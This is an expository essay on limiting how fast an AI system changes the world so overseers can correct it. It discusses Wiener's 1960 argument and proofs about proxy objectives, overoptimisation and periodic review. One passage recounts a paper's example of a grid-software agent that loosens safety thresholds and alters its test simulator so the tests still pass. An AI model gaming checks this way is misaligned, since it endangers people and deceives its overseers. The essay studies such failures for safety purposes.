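# Limiting how fast an AI system changes the world so that people can correct it in time

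## Why the speed of a machine matters to those who oversee it

An AI system that acts on the world can do harm faster than the people responsible for it can notice and stop the harm. This concern is about as old as AI research. One proposed remedy is a rate limit, which caps how much the system may change the world per unit of time. The longer people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, the lower the limit has to be.

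In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory follows its program correctly, but the program counts only output, so production continues after the bottles stop selling. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsalable stock may have bankrupted him. If the factory had run at half the speed, or if he had found out after three months, he would have had half as many unsold bottles.

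### Wiener's argument

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. He first gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed it the following May. He was arguing against the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore step in at any time and change its course. Wiener rejected both claims, but the flaw that concerns speed is the assumption that people can step in "at any time".

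Wiener began from the premise that machines act faster than people understand them. He granted that people may in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but denied that they can count on doing so before the machine has finished its task. A machine only has to be quicker than people, not cleverer, for their understanding to come too late. His evidence was the checkers programs of the day, which adjusted the weights in their strategy in the light of past games and could clearly outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The evidence is modest, since a surprising game of checkers hurts nobody and the programmer can study it afterwards at leisure. But it does show that a machine's performance can improve faster than people's understanding of it, and Wiener argued that the two have to advance together where a disaster is possible.

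Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, so correcting a machine takes information as well as an off switch. He compared the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but signals about the body's position do not reach the brain. The patient can move his legs but cannot stand, because he cannot tell when he is about to fall. Someone who has a working off switch but no timely information about what the machine is doing is in a similar position, because they cannot tell when to use it.

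Wiener's examples show that the delay can arise at different points. The factory owner could halt the lines at once if he knew, but he finds out too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water. He sees the flood immediately but doesn't know the charm that ends it, and Wiener remarked that he might have drowned while searching his master's books. A driver heading for a wall sees the danger and knows where the brake is, but may still hit the wall because reacting and braking take time.

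A machine's speed matters to the people overseeing it because the machine may not do what they want. Wiener's remaining premise is that people convey their purpose to a machine incompletely, and the machine pursues what they conveyed. His gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its designers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. The second edition of *Cybernetics* adds that "winning" in the game must therefore mean what people would mean by it in an actual war, and that getting this wrong would put them in immediate danger.

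Wiener concluded from these premises that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He said that one of the chief causes of danger in learning machines is that they operate on a much faster time scale than people.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel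 thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will form purposes of their own, and Wiener had invited it by also warning in his paper that the dominance of machines, which the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foretold, was coming nearer. Hong (2004) gives that warning a central place in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, a history of the decade's ideas about technology. But the bottle factory has no will either. It serves the purpose its owner specified and still ruins him. In the quoted lines, Samuel does not discuss how long people take to find out that they specified the wrong thing, or whether they can still do anything about it by then. If anything, his account makes timing more important, because when a machine can only follow its programmer's instructions, an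 error in them persists until a person corrects it.

Samuel held to his view. He called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a popular account of the dispute, also describes Wiener's prophecies as having failed.

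This seems fair as a verdict on the two decades after 1960, but it does not refute the conditional, because most machines of the period probably did not meet its "if" clause. Samuel observed that the automatic factory had been slow to arrive because connecting computers to the physical world was hard. A machine that calculates quickly but can change little outside itself gives people plenty of time to correct it. In the same papers, Samuel said that computers were a million times faster than the brain, and he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Together, these two statements come close to Wiener's worry in 1960 that a machine would carry out a human mistake much faster than a human could.

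### Two ways to satisfy the conditional

People can get a machine's purpose right before they start it, or they can keep its action slow enough to correct. Norbert Wiener contrasted these approaches in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* A designer who relies on a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process. The alternative is "a tentative foresight which goes up to a certain point", which people extend as new difficulties arise. Most human projects work this way. People compare their progress with what they expected, and because "the feedback goes through us", they can turn back before it is too late. Wiener thought catastrophe was much more likely when the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal.

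Getting a machine's purpose right in advance is hard partly because nobody can reliably tell whether they have done it. Wiener made a related point about "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way. Engineers can design a pump to fail by emptying itself because they already know that a pump under pressure may explode. The technique does little against a danger that nobody has recognised, and anything a designer forgot to include in a machine's purpose is likely to create such a danger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider it impractical, if not impossible, to give an autonomous system a complete specification of what people want.

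If a machine acts slowly, people don't have to know beforehand what its purpose leaves out, provided that somebody is watching closely enough to see the damage while it is still small and can do something about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized this idea and proved that, under certain assumptions, a bounded rate of change and regular human correction guarantee improvement. According to Wiener, a partial view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because technical limitations kept people from acting on it very effectively. Better machines remove some of that protection, and a deliberate limit on speed would restore part of it.

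The comparison with ataxia still applies, however. A slower system gives overseers more time, but this only helps if they use it to find out what is happening. A factory owner who never counts his stock will still go bankrupt if the factory runs slowly, though it will take longer.

### The basic terms

The *agent* is the AI system that acts on the world; in the bottle factory, it is the control program. The *overseer* is the person or institution that reviews the agent's effects and can correct or stop it; here, it is the owner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call them the robot and the human. The *proxy objective* is the goal the overseer gives the agent, which includes only some of the things the overseer cares about. The owner asked for output, but he also cared about sales and staying solvent, which his program left out.

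A *rate limit* is an upper bound on how much the agent may change the world per unit of time. It does not restrict how fast the agent computes. A program that controls a bottling line may compare a million production plans a second under a strict rate limit, as long as the bottles leave the line slowly.

Two lengths of time determine how strict the limit must be. The *review interval* is the time between the overseer's chances to change the agent's goal or stop it. The *response time* is the time from the start of a harmful change until a correction takes effect. The response time can be longer than the review interval, because a harmful change that starts just after one review can't be corrected until the next, and the correction may then take time to work.

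Some invented numbers show how these quantities fit together. Suppose the owner can afford to write off 300,000 bottles, and that in the worst case none of the factory's output sells. The stock that piles up before a correction is at most

rate limit × response time.

With a response time of 26 weeks, the factory must make no more than about 11,500 bottles a week to keep the loss affordable. If the owner instead reviews sales every four weeks and needs two weeks to shut the lines down, his worst-case response time falls to six weeks, and the factory can safely make 50,000 bottles a week. An agent can safely act faster when its overseer can respond faster, so a rate limit that ignores the overseer's response time has no clear justification.

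An *irreversible change* is one that nobody can undo with acceptable effort and loss within the time that matters. Wiener's phrase was "fast and irrevocable", and the danger depends on both properties. The owner can melt down surplus bottles and recover part of his money, so an overrun of a few weeks is a setback, whereas bankruptcy would be irreversible. If every harmful change were easy to reverse, the overseer could let a fast agent run and repair the damage afterwards. But even a very slow agent can take a small, irreversible step before anyone objects.

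### Other limits that a rate limit resembles

People also restrain AI systems, or propose to, by limiting things other than speed. The bottle factory can supply an example of each kind.

| Limit on | What it bounds | Example in the bottle factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | Change per unit of time | At most 50,000 bottles a week |
| Total impact | Change over the agent's whole period of operation | At most 300,000 bottles altogether |
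| Capability | What the agent is able to do at all | The program can run the existing lines but cannot buy materials or build new ones |
| Pace of AI development | How soon more capable agents appear | Makers of control programs wait two years before building the next generation |

A rate limit does not cap the total. A factory limited to 50,000 bottles a week passes 300,000 after six weeks and makes 2.6 million in a year, while a factory with a total cap of 300,000 might reach it in a day. The cap protects even an owner who never checks on the factory, but it also stops a factory whose bottles are selling well. Under a rate limit, the factory can stay useful for years, but the owner's safety depends on his reviews.

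In AI research, limits on total impact usually take the form of a penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an agent heavily for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. They also analyse a simpler version, in which the agent must leave everything outside its proxy objective unchanged. Neither version depends on how quickly a person can respond. The difficulty is getting an agent to avoid affecting the many things that nobody has listed for it.

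An agent's capability also doesn't determine how fast it changes the world. The apprentice's broom can only carry water, yet it nearly drowns him. A far more capable agent could change the world slowly if, for instance, each of its plans had to wait a week for a person's approval.

Of these, slowing AI development is the least like a rate limit, though both are called slowing AI down. Wiener had something like slower development in mind at the end of his 1960 paper, where he doubted that people always do better by rushing to use new powers. Slower development might help overseers indirectly, by giving them time to build better ways of noticing harm, but it does not change how fast an existing agent acts. If the next generation of control programs were delayed by two years, the program already in the factory could keep filling the warehouse at full speed.

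## Why pursuing a fixed, incomplete goal eventually does harm

The bottle factory's program ignored its owner's solvency. Leaving something out of a goal doesn't by itself damage what is left out, but pursuing the goal often does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to show why. In their model, everything people care about draws on the same limited resources, so an agent can increase the things its goal includes by taking from the things it leaves out.

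### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L. Each number is an *attribute*, a feature of the world that the overseer cares about. *True utility*, U(s), measures how good a state is for the overseer, taking every attribute into account. It rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

In the model, a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that increases with every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up part of a shared budget, which might represent money, time or attention. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

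The overseer cannot change the world directly and has to work through the agent. They give it a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the other L − J. The agent then changes the state continuously at a rate f(t), so that at time t the state is

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du.

A rate limit would be a bound on f(t), but the model has none at this stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also don't specify the agent's method. They assume only that every state along the way is feasible and that the agent eventually raises the proxy objective to the highest value the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value.

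### Theorem 1: the unmentioned attributes end at their minimum

If the state converges to some point s*, then every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there.

To prove this, suppose that an unmentioned attribute k is still above its minimum at s*. The agent could lower k slightly, which would free some of the budget because C rises with every attribute. It could then spend the freed budget on a mentioned attribute j. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on the proxy, which does not depend on k. So s* does not have the highest proxy score the agent could reach, and an agent that optimises completely would not have settled there.

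Because the proxy gives k no weight, the system will trade away any amount of k for any gain in j, however small, no matter how much the overseer values k. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a critical study of the model, the philosopher Sven Neth finds the same intuition in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's earlier comparison of such a system to the genie in the lamp.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The agent drives x to its minimum, which is what the overseer would have chosen, since a unit of y always adds twice as much utility as a unit of x. For the agent to do harm after a promising start, a trade that was worthwhile at first has to stop being worthwhile.

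### Diminishing returns in a recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this change with a quantity they call *sensitivity*. For attribute i it is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the true utility an attribute yields per unit of the shared budget spent on it. In the example with x and y, the sensitivities are fixed at 1 and 2. More often, an attribute's sensitivity falls as the attribute grows, either because people have less use for yet more of it or because each further unit costs more to produce.

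The main example is a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being high.

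Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level no matter which two attributes they included in the proxy.

Suppose the two mentioned attributes start at 1 each and the two unmentioned ones at 7 each. (These starting values are invented, but the formulas are the paper's.) The squares then add up to exactly 100, so the agent can raise one pair only by lowering the other. Suppose also that it treats the two attributes in each pair alike. Sensitivity here is 1/(2sᵢ).

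| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility | Sensitivity, mentioned | Sensitivity, unmentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.07 | grows without limit |

At the start, a unit of budget does seven times as much good in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being, so the agent's first trades help. When all four are at 5, the sensitivities are equal and no trade can do any more good. The agent keeps trading because the proxy is still rising. At the end, it gives up the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

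*Overoptimisation* is the pursuit of a proxy objective past the point where true utility starts to fall. The proxy does not show where that point is. Designers who watched only revenue and engagement would see steady improvement throughout.

### Theorem 2: when there is no limit to the loss

In the recommendation example, true utility stops falling at 14.14. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Theorem 2 is about worlds where the agent can keep lowering true utility.

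Another of Neth's examples can be extended to show this. It again has two attributes, x and y, with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. If y cannot fall below 0, the agent sets y to 0 and x to about 4.25, for a true utility of about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the agent lowers it to −10 and raises x to 4.32, and true utility drops to about −5.7. If y can fall to −100, true utility drops to about −95.7. Although x can never exceed 4.33, each further cut to y allows a slightly higher x, so the agent keeps cutting.

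Theorem 2 is the general version. Suppose that for every level of true utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Then for any u, however low, any incomplete proxy, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a value B such that if the attribute's minimum is below B, an agent that drives the proxy towards its highest value also drives true utility to u or lower. The converse also holds. If the compactness condition fails, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

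A set of this kind is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. If it is compact, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of budget or push the overseer's utility below u.

The proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states is compact, one state scores highest on the proxy among those with true utility of at least u. From there, the agent can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score, so its true utility must be below u. The agent eventually exceeds the first state's proxy score, and every state it reaches from then on has true utility below u.

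Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the condition holds under diminishing returns, meaning that each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. They assume that U and C are sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the cost of an extra unit never falls below some fixed positive amount. The agent's additions to the mentioned attributes are then worth less and less per unit of budget, while what it takes from the others is worth at least as much as before.

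### Premises a critic would reject

Theorem 2 requires that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a given world. If Neth's agent starts with both attributes at 2, true utility begins at 4 and ends at 4.25, so the overseer ends up slightly better off. The same can happen in the recommendation example. If the whole budget starts in well-being, the agent raises true utility from 10 to 14.14. So an overseer cannot conclude from Theorem 2 alone that a particular agent will leave them worse off. They would also need to know how low the unmentioned attributes can fall.

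Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible level. If nothing can be worse than some level m, then every feasible state has a utility of at least m. In this model the constraint alone sets no lower bound on states, so these states don't form a compact set. As an example, he squashes the sum x + y into the range between 0 and 1. The overseer still ranks every state as before and the agent still ends up in the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies. This seems right to me as a criticism of the words "arbitrarily low", which depend on how one measures utility.

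His replacement condition starts from a more modest idea, that in the best feasible states at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. Combined with Theorem 1, this means that an agent cannot settle in a best state, though it may still leave the overseer better off than at the start.

The theorems depend most on the assumption that all attributes compete for one resource. If an attribute missing from the goal uses none of that resource, lowering it frees nothing for the others, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails at that step. The agent might still damage the attribute by accident, but it gains nothing by doing so. Some attributes also support each other. If contented users stay on a site longer, an agent that maximises ad revenue has a reason to keep them contented for as long as that link holds. The theorems are therefore best read as applying to attributes that take resources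 to preserve. That still includes a lot, since safety checks, clean air and careful work all take money or time.

Both theorems also describe only where the agent ends up. Neth points out that working out how quickly it gets there requires further assumptions about its path. This matters for a rate limit because an overseer who knows only that true utility will fall "eventually" cannot work out how often to check.

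A goal can also be wrong because it gives the wrong weights to the things the overseer cares about, even if it includes them all. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose goals rise with every attribute the overseer cares about but weigh those attributes differently than the overseer does. It assumes that the feasible states are bounded and considers the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If any state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less, some goal of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful agent to η or below; otherwise, no such goal is guaranteed to do so. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the state it ranks highest can be one with as many meals as possible and no satisfaction.

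In the recommendation system, the frontier includes the state with ad revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, where true utility is only 10. A goal that mentions all four attributes but badly overweights revenue could therefore do more damage than the incomplete proxy did. However, Cross and colleagues prove only that such goals exist and do not address how likely training is to produce one. Their informal summary, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, adds that the worst cases disappear if the agent's valuation stays close enough to the human one in every possible state. They doubt that anyone could guarantee this, since a large disagreement in one tiny region is enough to violate this condition.

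### Fixed goals defined by outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion without assuming a shared resource or a list of attributes. Their agent knows its environment and chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome. The true objective and the proxy both score only the outcome.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best performance a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a highly capable agent that maximises a goal unrelated to what the designer wants, and rearranges the world accordingly. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

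Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true objective if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the threshold is from the second baseline, and roughly tracks the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the chosen outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative guesses, but they show why the total could be more information than a designer can supply.

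The paper also describes a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy goal is to have few outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

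A critic would probably first question the assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, which means that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Human preferences surely generalise further. Someone who dislikes blackouts in one city dislikes them in the next, and an agent that could learn such patterns might need far less information. On the other hand, true scores in this model lie between −1 and 1, so Neth's objection about utility with a worst possible level does not apply.

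### How far the right limit helps

Marklund and colleagues then restrict the agent so that it maximises λ times its expected proxy score, minus a penalty for departing from the harmless baseline policies, where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that if some baseline policies are at least sometimes better than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, the agent can do better than the baseline with some proxy and some positive λ. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, meaning that too much capability leads to catastrophe, while the right amount averts it and still produces something of value.

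The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true objective plus random noise. The noise averages out, so the first small increase in pressure raises true performance. But the gain may be tiny, and the theorem gives designers no method for finding the right λ or checking whether their own proxy works. The penalty also limits the agent's capability rather than its speed.

Some proxies are best not optimized at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward rises to about 0.67 as optimization pressure increases, then falls to 0.40. If the proxy instead overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

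The starting values also determine whether the recommendation system's proxy helps at first. If revenue and engagement, the attributes it includes, start at 1 each, the proxy does good for a while. If they start at 7 each, with diversity and well-being at 1, it does harm from the first step because it directs the budget to the attributes where the budget does the least good. A rate limit would slow that loss, but the overseer would have to change the proxy to turn it into a gain.

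## How frequent correction and bounded speed guarantee improvement

If an overseer can replace the proxy goal at each review, the goal only has to stay right until the next one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built this idea into a second version of their model. Their guarantee of improvement holds in this version if the agent wastes no resources. In a 2021 podcast interview (Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*), Hadfield-Menell said that proxies may not define what people want in the long run but can provide "local directions of improvement" if people update them fast enough.

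### The model with regular reviews

The attributes, the shared budget and true utility work as before. The new element is a fixed review interval, δ. Each review has three steps:

1. The overseer sees the current state of the world and the whole path that led to it. They then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off.
2. If the overseer switches the agent off, the state stops changing. Otherwise the agent chooses a path along which the proxy rises towards the highest value the constraint allows. If the proxy is the same as before, the agent continues on its old path.
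3. The agent follows its path for a time δ, until the next review.

Each proxy can still include only some of the attributes. If the overseer never changes the proxy, the setup is the same as the original model, where the agent eventually overoptimises.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume here that utility is concave, the constraint function is convex, and both are smooth. Roughly, this means that each equal step in one direction adds no more benefit than the step before it and uses up at least as much of what the constraint allows.

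The model reflects how people already manage deployed systems, by continually revising their objectives. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) compares this with contract law. A written contract cannot cover every case, so courts and social norms fill in the missing terms. An AI system's goal has similar gaps, and somebody has to keep filling them as circumstances change.

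### Proposition 3: reviews alone guarantee nothing

According to Proposition 3, if the overseer knows only that the agent will raise the proxy, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the agent off immediately, for a gain of zero.

The proof describes an agent that raises an attribute mentioned in the proxy at a tiny rate ε and lowers an unmentioned one at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.001 per day, a day's work adds 0.001 to the first attribute and takes 1,000 from the second. The agent has still met its only requirement, because the proxy has gone up. Some value of ε makes the result a loss however short the review interval is.

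This agent moves extremely fast, and a rate limit alone would cap the damage without securing a gain. An agent that may change the world by one unit a day can use almost all of that unit to lower the unmentioned attribute and almost none to raise the mentioned one. It would then do harm slowly every day, and the overseer would still do best to switch it off at the start.

### The efficient agent

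To get a positive result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it does not destroy resources. A state is efficiently reachable if it is feasible and no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy while leaving every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one attribute closer.

The paper's mathematical supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), gives an informal version in which the agent may lower unmentioned attributes as a side effect, but never without purpose. For example, an efficient recommendation system can still reduce content diversity, but only if it puts everything this frees toward revenue or engagement.

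Two facts follow, and the next proof uses both. An efficient agent never raises an unmentioned attribute, because returning it to its earlier level would free budget without lowering the proxy. The agent also never uses less of the budget than it did at the start, because it could spend the difference on restoring something it had cut.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell relaxes the definition slightly by counting only changes to the unmentioned attributes as disturbance, so the agent may change the mentioned ones by any amount.

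Efficiency is a strong assumption because it concerns how the agent works, and the overseer does not control that by choosing a goal. For example, a bottling program that ruins machinery without making any more bottles is inefficient at any speed.

### Theorem 3: an improvement neighbourhood exists

An efficient agent moves budget from the unmentioned attributes to the mentioned ones, so the overseer should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of budget.

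Suppose that J attributes are strictly more sensitive than all the others in the current state. The overseer puts these J in the proxy and defines it as

proxy(mentioned attributes) = U(mentioned attributes, other attributes frozen at their current values).

The proxy thus gives the mentioned attributes the same relative weights as true utility does, as long as the other attributes don't change. By Theorem 3, there is then an *improvement neighbourhood* around the current state. Any efficiently reachable state in it that has a higher proxy score than the current state also has higher true utility.

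The proof starts from the fact that a unit of budget adds strictly more true utility when spent on any of the J mentioned attributes than on any unmentioned one. There are therefore numbers α and g > 0 such that, near the current state, each mentioned attribute adds more than α + g per unit of budget and each unmentioned one adds less than α − g. If the agent moves m units of budget from unmentioned attributes to mentioned ones, true utility gains at least (α + g)m and loses at most (α − g)m, so the net gain is at least 2gm.

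This calculation treats utility and cost as straight lines, which they usually aren't. The error from ignoring their curvature is at most A × d², where d is the largest change in any attribute and A is a constant. So

change in true utility ≥ 2gm − A × d².

When d is small, the budget moved shrinks roughly in proportion to d, while the possible error shrinks with d², so the gain outweighs the error. Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.3d and A is 0.1. A change of 1 then raises utility by at least 0.2. At a change of 3, the two terms cancel, and beyond that the formula no longer rules out a loss.

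An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper compared Theorem 3 to a step of gradient descent, the standard method of lowering a function's value by taking many small steps in the steepest downhill direction. In the theorem, the steps go uphill and use only the J largest components of the slope. The reviewer was torn about whether the simplicity of the intuitions behind the results was a strength or a weakness. For a rate limit, it seems to be mostly a strength, because anyone who has trained a neural network knows that small steps improve things and overlong steps overshoot. The same reasoning explains why an agent should not move far between reviews.

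Theorem 3 doesn't use the compactness condition to which Neth objected, and its proof uses the assumptions about curvature only near the current state.

Hadfield-Menell suggests that the theorem may partly explain why optimisation tends to work out well in the short term. People write objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in circumstances close to the present, but those objectives go wrong once the world has changed enough.

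### Proposition 4: speed multiplied by interval

Proposition 4 adds time to Theorem 3, which is about distance. If the agent's speed stays below ε and reviews are δ apart, the agent can move no further than ε × δ between two reviews. If a ball of that radius around the current state fits inside the improvement neighbourhood, the agent cannot leave the neighbourhood before the next review, so any gain in the proxy during the interval comes with a gain in true utility.

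At the next review, the overseer finds the attributes that are now most sensitive and writes a new proxy for them. The argument then applies again in a neighbourhood of the new state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the condition as requiring that the agent not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react.

This guarantee depends only on the agent's speed multiplied by the time between reviews. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the overseer must review it ten times as often. An overseer who can review only a tenth as often must instead slow the agent to a tenth of its speed. Hadfield-Menell stresses the time between reviews, arguing that industrial AI processes should have a shorter delay between identifying unexpected consequences and adjusting the system.

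In the model, each correction takes effect at the moment of the review. If a correction takes longer, the product has to include the extra time.

After each review, true utility is guaranteed to stay above its level at that review until the next one. It may peak and start to fall in between, but the world will still be in a better state at each review than it was at the one before.

The guarantee of improvement depends on comparing true utility at every review. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows how a weaker comparison can fail for programs that repeatedly replace themselves with new versions. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, but the test for accepting a new version counts only tasks solved within a time limit. The paper proves that a run of accepted updates can raise the tested score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This could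 happen if each update makes one slow solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one. As a remedy, the paper suggests occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. An overseer who judges each interval by a convenient measure instead of true utility risks a similar decline, however slowly the agent acts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the agent must also leave the overseer free to change the agent's goal. Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, agrees and expects frequent updates to help with this too in many cases.

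### A two-attribute example

This made-up example has two attributes, a and b, neither of which can fall below 0. They share a budget of 10, so a + b = 10 when the agent uses all of it. True utility is √a + √b. At the start a is 1 and b is 9, so true utility is 1 + 3 = 4.

One unit of budget buys one unit of either attribute, so the sensitivities are 1/(2√a) and 1/(2√b). They start at 0.50 for a and 0.17 for b. The overseer therefore puts a in the proxy, and an efficient agent starts moving units from b to a.

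| a | b | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

True utility peaks when the attributes are equal, returns to its starting level when a reaches 9, and ends at 3.16. At the first review, it is above its starting level if the agent has transferred fewer than 8 units by then.

| Transfer per day | First review after | Units transferred | a at the review | True utility at the review |
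| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 days | 7 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 1 day | 7 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 12 hours | 5 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 1 day | 9 (all of b) | 10 | 3.16 |

At 1 unit a day, true utility is still above its starting level at a weekly review, although it has been falling since the fourth day. At 7 units a day, the overseer has to review daily to get the same result. At 10 units a day, even a daily review comes too late, because true utility drops below its starting level after about 19 hours and the agent uses up b before the day is over.

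The weekly schedule leaves only one day to spare. If the overseer needs two days after the review to change the goal, the agent will have reached a = 10 by then.

The outcome in this example also depends heavily on the agent's efficiency. A wasteful agent moving at the same pace could cut b by 7 in a week while barely raising a, which would leave true utility at about 2.41 at the first review.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure speed as a Euclidean norm, the straight-line distance the state covers per unit of time, rather than as the transfer rate used here. A transfer of 1 unit a day raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1, so its speed by their measure is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The permitted distance is longer by the same factor, about 11.3 instead of 8, so the conclusions do not change.

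### Why a fixed limit fails near the optimum

The amount the agent may transfer depends on where it starts. True utility is the same at a and at 10 − a, so from any a below 5 the agent can transfer up to

10 − 2a

units before utility returns to its level at the last review. That is 8 units from a = 1, 4 units from a = 3 and only 2 units from a = 4. At a = 5 it is zero.

Suppose the agent transfers 1 unit a day and the overseer reviews every three days. At the first review, a is at 4 and true utility is 4.45. Since a is still slightly more sensitive than b, the overseer keeps it in the proxy, as Theorem 3 recommends. Three days later, a is at 7 and true utility has fallen to 4.38. The speed and the review interval haven't changed, but the improvement neighbourhood has shrunk, so the agent left it before the second review.

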